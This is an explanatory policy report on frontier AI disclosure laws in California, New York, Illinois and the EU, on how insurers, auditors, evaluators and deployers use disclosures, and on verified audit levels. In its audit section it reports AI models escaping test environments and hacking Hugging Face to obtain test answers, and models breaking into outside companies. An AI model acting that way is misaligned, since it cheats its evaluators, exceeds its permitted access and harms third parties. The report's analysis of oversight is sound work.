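# Mandatory disclosure of frontier AI safety evaluations and the role of intermediaries

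## What developers must disclose, and who reads it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The handful of companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, usually test whether a new model could help someone cause very serious harm, for instance by building a biological weapon, before they release it. Until recently, each company chose how much of that testing to make public. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have now made some of this disclosure mandatory.

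California's legislature stated its reasons for SB 53 in the law itself. It found that the major developers already published safety policies voluntarily, but that some reported too little and too unevenly to protect the public. It also found that more transparency could advance "accountability, competition, and public trust" (AGORA's archived copy of the statute, *California SB 53*, 2025). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, adds that the disclosures should supply evidence for later policy, because AI changes so fast that governments risk legislating too early or too late.

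Most citizens cannot judge a technical account of how a model was tested for bioweapons risk. Publication can change how developers behave only if someone else reads the account and responds in a way the developer notices. Outside testers, auditors, insurers and the firms that use the models could all do this. They are *intermediaries*, meaning parties between the developer and the public that read, check, price or act on safety information.

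### Safety evaluations

A safety evaluation tests a model for capabilities or tendencies that could contribute to serious harm, or tests how well its safeguards work. To test a capability, evaluators give the model a task and score the result. To test a tendency, they put the model in a situation where it could, for example, deceive its operator, and record how often it does. To test safeguards, they try to get help from the model that the developer has trained it to refuse.

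Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested how much the model could help people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan. One group used ordinary internet resources, while another also had the model without its usual safeguards. The plans from the group with the model scored about two and a half times as high as the other group's. Anthropic published this result in the model's system card, the long technical document that accompanies a release. The company concluded that it could not rule out the level of danger for which its own policy required stricter protection, and it released the model under that protection.

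A ratio of two and a half means little by itself. An expert reader would want to know how many people took part, how widely their scores varied, who graded the plans, and what ratio the company had decided beforehand to treat as dangerous.

### What the laws require

The three American laws share a "core regulatory template" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's text defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or begun to train one. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial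 Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat these definitions almost word for word.

All three laws concern "catastrophic risk", which they define narrowly. The model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A model that gives thousands of customers bad medical advice falls outside the definition.

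Large developers must publish two kinds of document. The *frontier AI framework* is a standing account of how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. It covers ten subjects, including the company's capability thresholds, safeguards, use of third parties, and security for model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). The *transparency report* accompanies each new or substantially modified model, and developers may include it in a system card.

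In the European Union, the AI Act binds developers, and a Code of Practice for general-purpose models sets out steps they can take to comply. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by the evaluation organisation METR, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, so it must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means.

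| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Signatories follow the Code from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Who is covered** | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | Companies with a model of at least 10^25 operations deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver |
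| **What the public sees** | Framework; transparency report for each new model | The same, with a framework that gives practices "in detail" | The same, plus a summary and a redacted copy of each year's audit report | Summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| **What goes only to government** | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports, normally within 15 days | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | Fuller framework and model reports; serious-incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
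| **Published evaluation results** | Summaries | Summaries | Summaries, in machine-readable form | High-level descriptions |
| **Outside evaluators** | Large developers must state how far they took part | As in California | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | The Code asks signatories to engage them, except for models "similarly safe or safer" |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

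The EU fines come from Article 101 of the AI Act, and the rule on public summaries from the Code's measure on public transparency.

For expert readers, the most important limit in the American statutes is that they require only summaries. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the involvement of third-party evaluators, but it need not publish scores, sample sizes or test materials. The statutes do not prescribe any particular test, and each developer sets its own thresholds for when a capability becomes unacceptable. A developer may make redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

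The documents still have some legal force. A large developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so its once-voluntary promises become enforceable when it publishes them. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by promising less. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which at least gives outsiders a chance to object. The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

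Intermediaries see much less of what happens before release. Companies often use a model internally, for research or for writing software, before they sell it. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use, by default every three months. All three states exempt these summaries and the reports of individual incidents from public-records requests. The states will instead publish annual reports with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. An insurer could not find out from these reports which developer had suffered an incident.

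Illinois goes furthest on verification. It is the first state to require developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor may read the unredacted documents, but the developer can require it to do so on company premises and take no copies. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, describe material deviations and assess internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The audit covers compliance with the duties to write, follow and publish a framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could easily pass.

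Lawyers read the Illinois timetable differently. The Act sets a date of January 2028 for the framework and the audits but no separate date for the transparency reports. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* also puts the reports in 2028, whereas the law firm Wilson Sonsini says most provisions start in January 2027. The later date seems more natural for large developers' risk summaries, because these cover assessments under a framework that the Act does not require before 2028.

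The Code of Practice sets more demanding standards for evaluations than the American laws do. Kodama and Chen report that, where the risk assessment calls for it, evaluators should have adequate computing power and staff, documentation, and access to the model, which may include its internal activations and a version with minimal safeguards. The Code recommends at least twenty business days of access before release. Independent external evaluators should also receive adequate resources. In California, a developer need only describe its approach to using third parties and state how far they took part, and it may lawfully report that they took no part.

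### Enforcement and the federal question

Only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties in each of the three states, and New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under their Acts. A $1 million penalty is only 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a firm at the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. New York's legislature originally passed penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, but the final text cut them to $1 million and $3 million.

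New York has placed its oversight in a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers. The office can also make rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The department already supervises insurers, so the agency that receives developers' confidential risk summaries will also oversee companies that might one day insure those developers. The Act lets the office share the summaries with other government bodies but does not provide a way to share them with insurers.

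The disclosure laws had little enforcement history by December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws had yet to take effect, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were a few months old. California's law had been in force for almost a year, yet Ziosi still describes basic choices about early implementation, such as how detailed a framework must be and how the state should sort incident information.

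Federal law could still displace the state regimes. IAPP reports that the White House has issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws through Justice Department lawsuits and reduced broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself; that takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, written after the Illinois signing in July 2026, calls federal action on AI regulation "absent", and in November Ziosi described the federal government as still grappling with the same questions. The states have partly prepared for a federal regime. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and all three states allow their officials to accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting, though Illinois will do so only if the federal rules also require independent audits.

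### Four kinds of intermediary

**Third-party evaluators**, such as METR, test the model themselves. They want to know what it can do when someone makes a serious effort to draw out its capabilities, so they need time with it before release and, ideally, a version without safeguards. Their main power over a developer is to publish a finding, or to say publicly that the developer gave them too little access to reach one. A finding that contradicts the system card could embarrass the company and alert an attorney general to a misleading statement. But the state laws give evaluators no right to access models, and they generally work by invitation.

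**Auditors** examine the developer more than the model. They use documents that the public does not see to compare the developer's claims and practices with a standard. For example, they check whether the company ran the tests that its framework promised and whether the responsible managers reviewed the results before release. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as a step beyond relying on documents that developers write about themselves. California's auditor laws and the verification bills in Congress have the same aim. An auditor can report a deviation, qualify its opinion or refuse to give one. Illinois requires the developer to publish the report, so a refusal would be hard to hide.

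**Insurers** need to know how likely a loss is, how large it could be, and whether one fault in a model could produce claims from many customers at once. A score on a bioweapons test helps only if an underwriter, who assesses risks for the insurer, can use it to estimate the probability of a payout. The insurer can then raise the price, attach conditions (such as an outside evaluation before each release), exclude certain losses or decline to cover the developer. These measures directly affect the developer's costs, but only if it wants insurance, which none of the three state laws requires.

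**Deployers** are the firms and public bodies that use a developer's model in their own products or operations. A hospital or a bank wants to know whether the model will fail in its own use, whether it leaks data, and who pays if something goes wrong. The transparency report lists the intended uses and any general restrictions, but the risk summaries cover catastrophes that most buyers will never see as their own problem. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* still predicts that the law may affect New York businesses outside its direct reach through vendor diligence, the checks a firm makes before it buys. A deployer can ask questions, write safety terms into a contract, or buy from a competitor. The leverage it gains from threatening to switch depends on whether a comparable model exists and how large a customer it is.

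### The chain from a test to a response

For disclosure to influence a developer through any of these parties, five things have to happen in order:

1. The developer or an outside evaluator runs a test and obtains a result.
2. The developer discloses the result.
3. An intermediary understands what the result means.
4. The intermediary acts on it.
5. The developer answers by changing something, such as its safeguards, its release date or its next round of tests.

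A break in any link stops the effect. As an illustration, suppose each of the five links holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. All five would then hold only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). This is why a disclosure law can look sound clause by clause and still achieve little.

The bioweapons trial shows how disclosure can fail. A developer might never run such a trial, because no state law names the tests it must perform. It might run the trial but report in a single sentence that the model stayed below the company's threshold, which may satisfy a duty to summarise but gives an expert nothing to check. An insurer might read the full scores but have no way to use them to set a premium. A bank might understand the scores and keep buying anyway, because it does not expect to pay for an epidemic.

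The laws mainly address the second link. Illinois's audits and machine-readable summaries give some support to the third, and the Code of Practice's standards for evaluators strengthen the first. The American statutes barely address the fourth, since they don't require insurers to factor the information into premiums or deployers to consult it. The fifth depends as much on financial incentives as on law, because a developer that gains more from an early release than it loses in premiums, customers and fines has little reason to wait.

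## The case for disclosure aimed at expert readers

Most disclosure rules assume that the people they protect will read the document, as when a shopper reads a food label or a borrower reads a loan form. Hardly anyone outside the field will read a frontier developer's transparency report, so the case for the AI laws has to rest on other readers. The most developed version of that case comes from insurance law, where *Transparently Opaque* (Schwarcz, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of disclosure.

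*Summary disclosure* gives the end user a few simplified facts. Schwarcz concedes that most attempts to mandate it have failed, usually because the documents were long and reached consumers after they had bought. He thinks it can work if the regulator picks a small number of facts, puts them on a uniform form, tests the form on ordinary people, and makes sure consumers see it before they buy. *Full disclosure* puts a large body of standardised information online for people who know how to use it, including market intermediaries, journalists, consumer groups, academics, sophisticated buyers, and officials who have no direct access to the data.

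Securities law is the standard example. Companies that issue shares must publish exhaustive reports, which few investors read. Those few trade on what they learn, which moves the share price, so even investors who have read nothing pay a price that roughly reflects the information. The safety of an AI model has no equivalent price. A developer's shares may be publicly traded, but a poor result on a bioweapons test will lower their value only if investors expect it to cost the company money. Disclosure about AI must therefore influence developers in some other way.

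### Three routes from data to conduct

Schwarcz describes three ways in which full disclosure can work where no market price carries the information.

Outsiders can use the disclosed data to build tools such as ratings, apps and comparison sites. The regulator then does not have to guess which presentation people will understand, because competing tool-makers will try several. This depends on every company reporting in the same format, because data in different formats can be too expensive to collect and clean.

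Watchdogs can also discipline the market directly by evaluating products and sharing the results with buyers. After the US Department of Labor put details of 401(k) retirement plans online, one firm used them to rate the plans, and Schwarcz credits the ratings with lowering fees. He adds that the threat of such scrutiny alone may deter companies from putting unfair terms in contracts.

Finally, outsiders can hold the regulator to account. Using California's data on health insurers' claim denials, the California Nurses' Association pointed out that the state's six largest insurers had rejected about one claim in five in the first half of 2009. The state's attorney general then opened an investigation, without any patient having to read the data or change insurer.

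Of these routes, accountability looks the most promising under the American AI laws. Comparison tools would require common measurements, but each developer chooses its own tests. Illinois's machine-readable format will save researchers some copying, but it cannot make two different tests comparable. Market discipline would require customers who care about catastrophic risk. Accountability requires only one competent reader and one official who responds. A researcher who notices that a transparency report omits an assessment promised in the developer's framework has found a possible violation of the law. Only the attorney general can sue over it, but the discrepancy will be harder to ignore once the researcher has published it.

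Full disclosure does not always have these effects. Schwarcz himself cites the argument that credit rating agencies had to publish their track records but the more accurate agencies gained nothing. Even the best-known critics of mandated disclosure, Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, accept that it can help the public when sophisticated intermediaries read the disclosed information, though they think such cases are rare.

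### Heavy regulation with little publication

Schwarcz developed these ideas to explain why American states, at the time he wrote, published very little about how each insurer treated its customers, even though they regulate insurers more closely than almost any other financial business. The states restrict prices, dictate policy terms and set capital requirements, and many of them approve policy documents before an insurer may use them.

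Most states already collected the missing information. They required car and home insurers to report how often they denied claims, how quickly they paid, and how often policyholders sued them, but released only totals. In Kansas, one car insurer took over sixty days to pay 80 percent of its claims. In Ohio in 2009, the average home insurer closed about 21 percent of claims without payment, but around a fifth of the 150 reporting companies closed more than 30 percent that way, and four closed more than half. A homeowner in Ohio could learn that such companies existed but not which ones they were.

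In 2008 a committee of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, proposed to publish some of the figures for individual companies. Trade groups lobbied against the plan, arguing that the data could reveal proprietary information. The association gave itself a year to decide whether the data were confidential. According to Schwarcz, it never returned to the question, and regulators went on treating the data as confidential.

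He offers several explanations. Insurers have a good deal of influence over their regulators, some of whom hope for jobs in the industry or depend on its campaign contributions. Publication would also let outsiders judge the regulators' work. Legislators earn little credit from voters for a reform that works indirectly. And the states originally modelled insurance regulation on utility regulation, which concentrates on prices.

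The AI laws risk repeating this pattern for incidents. California's anonymised annual reports will leave readers in much the same position as the Ohio homeowner. Secrecy is easier to justify here than it was for the insurers, because an incident report may describe a weakness that someone else could still exploit, and a developer may report more candidly if it expects confidentiality. The danger of exploitation justifies withholding technical details, perhaps for a limited time, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold the developer's name permanently.

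### Whose decision has to change

A separate body of research on disclosure rules starts from the people who use the information. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil describe a cycle in which a company or public body discloses something, and users notice it, understand it and change their choices. The discloser notices this and changes its product or practices, which alters what it discloses next. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window fits this well because diners see it while still choosing where to eat, and the owner can see whether customers stay away. They argue that a rule works when the information becomes "embedded" in the everyday decisions of both users and disclosers.

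The book's title can confuse readers because Schwarcz uses the same two words more narrowly, to mean data published mainly for experts. But he cites the book to support the view that well-designed *summary* disclosure can succeed.

Both accounts treat publication as a way to change the discloser's conduct, and both hold that whether it does so depends largely on the rule's design. Fung, Graham and Weil, however, would first ask which decision the information should change and whether the person making that decision could use the information at the time. Schwarcz is more willing to publish a large amount of standardised data and let intermediaries find uses the legislature did not foresee. In Fung, Graham and Weil's cycle, users' choices put pressure on the discloser, whereas in Schwarcz's account a watchdog may go straight to the regulator.

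Neither account fits the American AI laws well. A bank's purchasing department has no routine that would use the result of a bioweapons test, so the cycle may stop before anyone changes a choice. Expert readers could make up for this, but they need detail in a common format, and the statutes require only summaries in whatever form the developer prefers. Those summaries could easily be too technical for the public and not detailed enough for experts. The strongest argument for disclosure to expert readers is therefore also an argument for requiring more disclosure than the American laws now do.

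Disclosure to expert readers has a limit, because the full materials of a biological or cyber evaluation might help an attacker. Developers could publish sample sizes, scoring rules and the strength of their safeguards without much danger. But they may have to let only a small group of vetted readers see the most sensitive material in full, and the public would then depend on those readers' honesty and competence.

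The comparison with insurance also fails because Schwarcz's insurers disclose information about themselves to outsiders, whereas insurers in AI policy are among the readers of disclosures. They differ from other readers, such as nurses' associations and journalists, in two ways that matter for the argument.

Even without a disclosure law, an insurer can make a developer fill in a long questionnaire, demand test results under a confidentiality agreement, and refuse cover if the answers are poor. A very large customer or investor has similar bargaining power. Public disclosure matters most to those who lack it, such as academics, small deployers, journalists and legislators. It still has some value for an insurer, which can compare a developer's confidential answers with what the developer has disclosed publicly.

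Second, an insurer that discovers something about a developer's risks has good reason to keep it private, because it can then price the policy better than its competitors. Schwarcz calls insurance "almost uniquely built on proprietary information", and suggests that this culture helps to explain why the industry resists transparency. An insurer might therefore put real pressure on a developer without adding anything to the public record. If a disclosure law relies on insurers to pass its effects on to society, those effects will come through premiums and policy conditions, if at all, and hardly ever through publication.

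### Why voluntary disclosure may fall short

If expert readers reward good safety practices, developers with good practices should want to publish them, so a law may seem unnecessary. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom gave this objection its classic form in separate papers in 1981. Their argument, known as *unravelling*, is that companies will reveal everything voluntarily.

Suppose three developers' safety practices deserve scores of 9, 6 and 3. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it at no cost. Outsiders know nothing about any particular developer, so they treat the three scores as equally likely and reward each developer according to the score they expect it to have.

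1. If nobody publishes, outsiders expect the average, which is 6, from every developer. The developer with 9 would gain 3 points by publishing, so it publishes.
2. Outsiders realise that any developer with a 9 would have published. A silent developer must have a 6 or a 3, and the average of those is 4.5. The developer with 6 now gains by publishing too.
3. Only a developer with a 3 still has no reason to publish. Outsiders therefore read silence as a 3, and the worst developer gains nothing by hiding its score.

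Critics of mandatory securities disclosure make a similar argument, as Schwarcz notes. They say a company will volunteer what investors want to know, because investors who suspect it of hiding something will pay less for its shares.

The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that outsiders know the developer has a score to reveal. Suppose instead that there are six developers, two each at scores of 9, 6 and 3, and only one of each pair has run the test. The tested 9 and the tested 6 publish. The untested 9, 6 and 3 and the tested 3 are silent. Outsiders can't tell these four apart, so they credit each with the average, (9 + 6 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 5.25. The tested 3 stays silent because it would be credited with only 3 if it published. The tested 6 still does better by publishing, since 6 is more than 5.25, and the unravelling stops there.

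Ronald Dye analysed this kind of case in 1985. Developers gain less from hiding bad results as testing becomes more common. If nine developers in ten had run the test, most of the silent developers would have bad results, and the silent group's average would fall to 3.75. A law can speed this up by making every developer state whether it ran a particular test. The American statutes only partly do this, because they require summaries but do not name the tests. If a report contains nothing specific about sabotage by the model, for example, a reader may be unable to tell whether the developer never tested for it or hid an awkward result behind a general sentence.

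The second assumption is that outsiders can verify what a developer publishes. If they can't, the developer with a 3 can claim a 9 as easily as the developer that deserves it. If all three claim a 9, sensible readers ignore the claims and go back to expecting a 6 from everyone. They then rate the best developer 3 points too low and the worst 3 points too high, and neither has much reason to spend money on improvement.

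Penalties for false statements can restore some credibility. In the example, a developer with a 3 gains 6 points if readers believe its claim to have a 9. If the authorities catch one such lie in ten, the fine has to exceed 60 points to deter lying. The state laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a leading developer could probably gain far more from an early release than California's maximum fine of $1 million. Most dubious claims about evaluations will not be outright lies in any case. A developer can report a true result from a weak test, or from a test in which the evaluators made little effort to draw out what the model could do.

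Insurance suggests further reasons why unravelling may not occur. If the theory held, insurers that paid claims promptly would have campaigned for publication, and they did not. Schwarcz thinks they may have resisted partly from habit. They may also have feared attracting high-risk customers, though he considers this danger small. Good insurers can already reach the customers they want through advertising and agents, so publication would bring them modest benefits. It might harm them if weaker competitors improved and took their niche. Similarly, an AI developer with a reputation for caution may gain more from being the only cautious one than from a rule that pushes its rivals to catch up.

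The record of frontier developers fits the pessimistic view better, since they published voluntarily but unevenly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found that the industry had not settled on norms for transparency and that "systemic opacity in key areas" remained. A mandate addresses developers' failure to disclose, but it does not by itself allow anyone to check their claims.

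### "Trust but verify"

California's policy is meant to address both problems. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the California Report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter frontier AI bill. The working group proposed principles under the motto "trust but verify", without endorsing any particular legislation. Under these principles, policymakers should draw on companies' expertise, because companies know the most about their models, and require them to publish. Policymakers should also set clear standards for publication and make sure that someone independent can check the claims.

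Bommasani and colleagues do not expect developers' own documents to be enough. They want protection for whistleblowers, who may know what those documents leave out, and a *safe harbour* to shield third-party evaluators who test models in good faith. Evaluators need this because a developer can ban them from its service. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* quotes the California report as saying that companies discourage safety research "by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers". According to the article, the report would also have developers disclose the results of pre-deployment tests.

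SB 53 adopted these ideas selectively, and has so far done more for the "trust" half of the motto than for the "verify" half. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main obligations, of which two concern whistleblowing and none gives outside evaluators a safe harbour. The state also set no common standard for the tests.

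Its supporters can reply that disclosure also informs legislators, a purpose it can serve even if no developer changes its behaviour now. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". They develop the idea with eleven co-authors in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report of November 2026, which calls the choice between legislating too early and too late an *evidence dilemma*. They expect disclosure to produce information in the meantime. On this view, a transparency report that no insurer or customer acts on may still be worth having if legislators learn from it.

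However, the information must be reliable to serve that purpose. A legislature that relies on selective summaries could conclude that the risks are under control when developers have merely chosen easy tests. Singer and his co-authors give government bodies the job of verifying industry claims and say that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". They present SB 53 as a first step and say it should not be the last. The report discloses that several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the matter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California emergency office that receives developers' reports. These moves do not refute the report's argument, but readers should know about them when they assess the trust it expresses in the companies' expertise.

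On November 18, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations for the state to set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). This is roughly what the evidence-generating argument predicts, with a state starting with disclosure, learning more, and then regulating. But the recommendations followed dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, so it is hard to know how much the developers' transparency reports contributed.

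A common worry about disclosure is that politicians will adopt it as an easy substitute for rules on conduct. Schwarcz calls the worry politically reasonable but sees no logical conflict between disclosure and conduct rules. He points to American laws on credit cards, health insurance and banking that combined new disclosures with new restrictions. California may be moving in the same direction, although the recommendations there are not yet law.

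### Disclosure as a basis for markets

The California Report is written mainly for policymakers, while *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) addresses people with money at stake. It argues that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence (the checks made before buying into a company) all need reliable information about AI systems. At present, developers know far more about their systems than insurers, auditors, buyers and investors do. Standardised disclosure would let an insurer set a price, a buyer write requirements into a contract, and an investor compare two companies. A developer that reduced its risks could then expect cheaper capital and more contracts, which would give its competitors a reason to follow.

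They express an investor's view of a project as a *risk-adjusted value*:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how widely returns may vary, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. They then let λ depend on *information asymmetry* I, the gap between what the developer and the investor know:

λ(I) = λ₀ · e^(s·I)

λ₀ is the investor's aversion to risk under full transparency, and s describes how the investor reacts to missing information. Take a project with an expected return of 10, a σ of 8 and a λ₀ of 0.5. With full transparency its value is 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6. Now let I equal 1. If s is 0.5, the investor becomes more cautious, λ rises to about 0.82, and the value drops to 3.4. If s is −0.5, the investor becomes careless, λ falls to about 0.30, and the value climbs to 7.6.

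Missing information can therefore lead a nervous investor to put too little into a sound developer, or an investor enthusiastic about AI to put too much into a reckless one. Disclosure would correct both mistakes, but it would take money away from the risky project only in the second case. The model does not show which case is more common. Its formula is also odd, because one would expect a safety report to change an investor's estimate of the returns or their variability at least as much as the investor's taste for risk.

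The practical proposals call for more disclosure than the state laws do. Tomei and colleagues suggest that developers report each quarter how much they spend on computing for each stage of training, for safety work and for running their models. They also want developers to report the scale, frequency and outcomes of *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and the risks found. Finally, they propose condensing complicated risks into one metric or a small set that investors and insurers without AI expertise can understand.

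That last proposal moves back towards summary disclosure, but for financial professionals instead of consumers. Companies could still improve a published number without improving what it is supposed to measure, as Schwarcz warns about consumer disclosures. Tomei and colleagues have a similar worry about "safety washing". They attribute superficial compliance in environmental and social investing partly to inconsistent metrics, and hope that a standard would prevent a repeat. A standard makes companies easier to compare, but companies also learn from it exactly which number to improve. An expert reader would still need the underlying detail to notice when a company had improved only the number.

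Trade secrets are a less serious obstacle than developers sometimes suggest. Tomei and colleagues point to drug companies, which disclose their trial methods and regulatory milestones while protecting their formulas. Cost matters more for small firms. Tomei and colleagues cite research in which a 200 percent rise in compliance costs takes a startup from a 13 percent operating margin to a 7 percent loss, and they want duties to vary with firm size, as they already do under the state laws' revenue threshold.

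Their argument is weakest for the harms that the state laws single out. E(X) covers the investor's private returns and leaves out damage to other people unless someone deliberately adds it. If a model gives bad advice to a bank's customers, the bank may sue or cancel its contract, and the loss will reduce the developer's expected returns. If a model helps cause an epidemic, most of the losses will fall on people who never dealt with the developer, and the total damage could far exceed the company's assets. Better information would not make investors count losses they do not expect to bear. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society, and those forces leave a large gap for catastrophic risk. Liability law or regulation would first have to make the developer bear more of the losses.

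## The case for verified audits

An investor or attorney general who reads a transparency report has only the developer's own account of its tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that more publication cannot fix this by itself. It calls for independent experts to check developers' claims using non-public information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

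One reason for verified audits is that some details should stay secret. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how a model could contribute to a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, because an attacker could use it. They may also run a dangerous system only inside the company, where no customer or outside researcher can test it. Brundage and colleagues think developers could and should publish more than they do, but expect non-public information to become more important as models grow more capable.

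Readers need expertise to interpret the details that developers publish, and they can rarely tell from them whether a test result applies to the product on sale or whether anyone softened or left out a bad finding.

Developers also have a conflict of interest. The same company that wants to release a model quickly decides whether it is too dangerous to release, and its managers may press the safety team to narrow a test or sign off early. Brundage and colleagues compare this with the Boeing 737 MAX, where they think regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer.

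Two incidents disclosed in July 2026 support the case for verified audits. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, say that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This is too strong for the first incident, which Hugging Face's security team had noticed itself, but fits the second much better because Anthropic had overlooked the break-ins until it looked for them.

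Many of the people making this case have a stake in it. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verification. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models, and from the AI Underwriting Company, which works on AI insurance.

### What an audit adds to an evaluation

An evaluation measures what a model does, and verification establishes whether a particular claim is true. In an audit, as Brundage and colleagues use the term, the auditor does both, verifying the company's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against a standard.

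The auditor also has to judge how much a single test result shows about the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term *abstraction error* for a correct finding about one part that misleads people about the whole. An evaluator might show that a company's main chatbot is well protected while its engineers use an internal version with wider permissions and weaker controls. The company might relax a filter a week after the test. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may still help with them when software links dozens of its answers into a longer task. Even the best filters on a public service can't stop a thief who copies the model's weights and runs the model without those filters.

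To catch such errors, auditors would examine computing hardware and management as well as models. Records of computing use can point to a training run that the company did not mention. Interviews and meeting notes can show whether the people responsible for a release followed the written procedure. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

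The value of an audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. In Illinois, auditors will mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also apply regulations and industry best practice, and choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. But they say standards for assessing frontier AI are still at an early stage, so much will depend on the auditor's judgement for some years.

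### The four assurance levels

Audits differ greatly in depth, so a reader who learns only that a developer "passed an audit" cannot tell how much to trust the result. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access | Reliance on the company's word | What the auditor can conclude | Feasibility, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1: limited** | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of a model through its programming interface, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Heavy | The system examined has no glaring faults | Feasible, with early pilots complete |
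| **AAL-2: moderate** | Several months; some access to model internals, test logs, incident records, unredacted safety documents and staff | Partial: the auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes that its samples are representative and that nobody is deceiving it | The company did what it claimed in the areas examined | Early to mid-2026, given work on confidentiality and common methods |
| **AAL-3: high** | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Small: the auditor assumes that the monitoring works | The claim is very likely true, and the company has no major undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027, with large investments soon |
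| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Minimal: the methods assume a company determined to cheat | The claim holds even against well-funded deception | Possibly late 2027, with large investments soon |

The first two levels can expose mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They mention AAL-4 as a possible way to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

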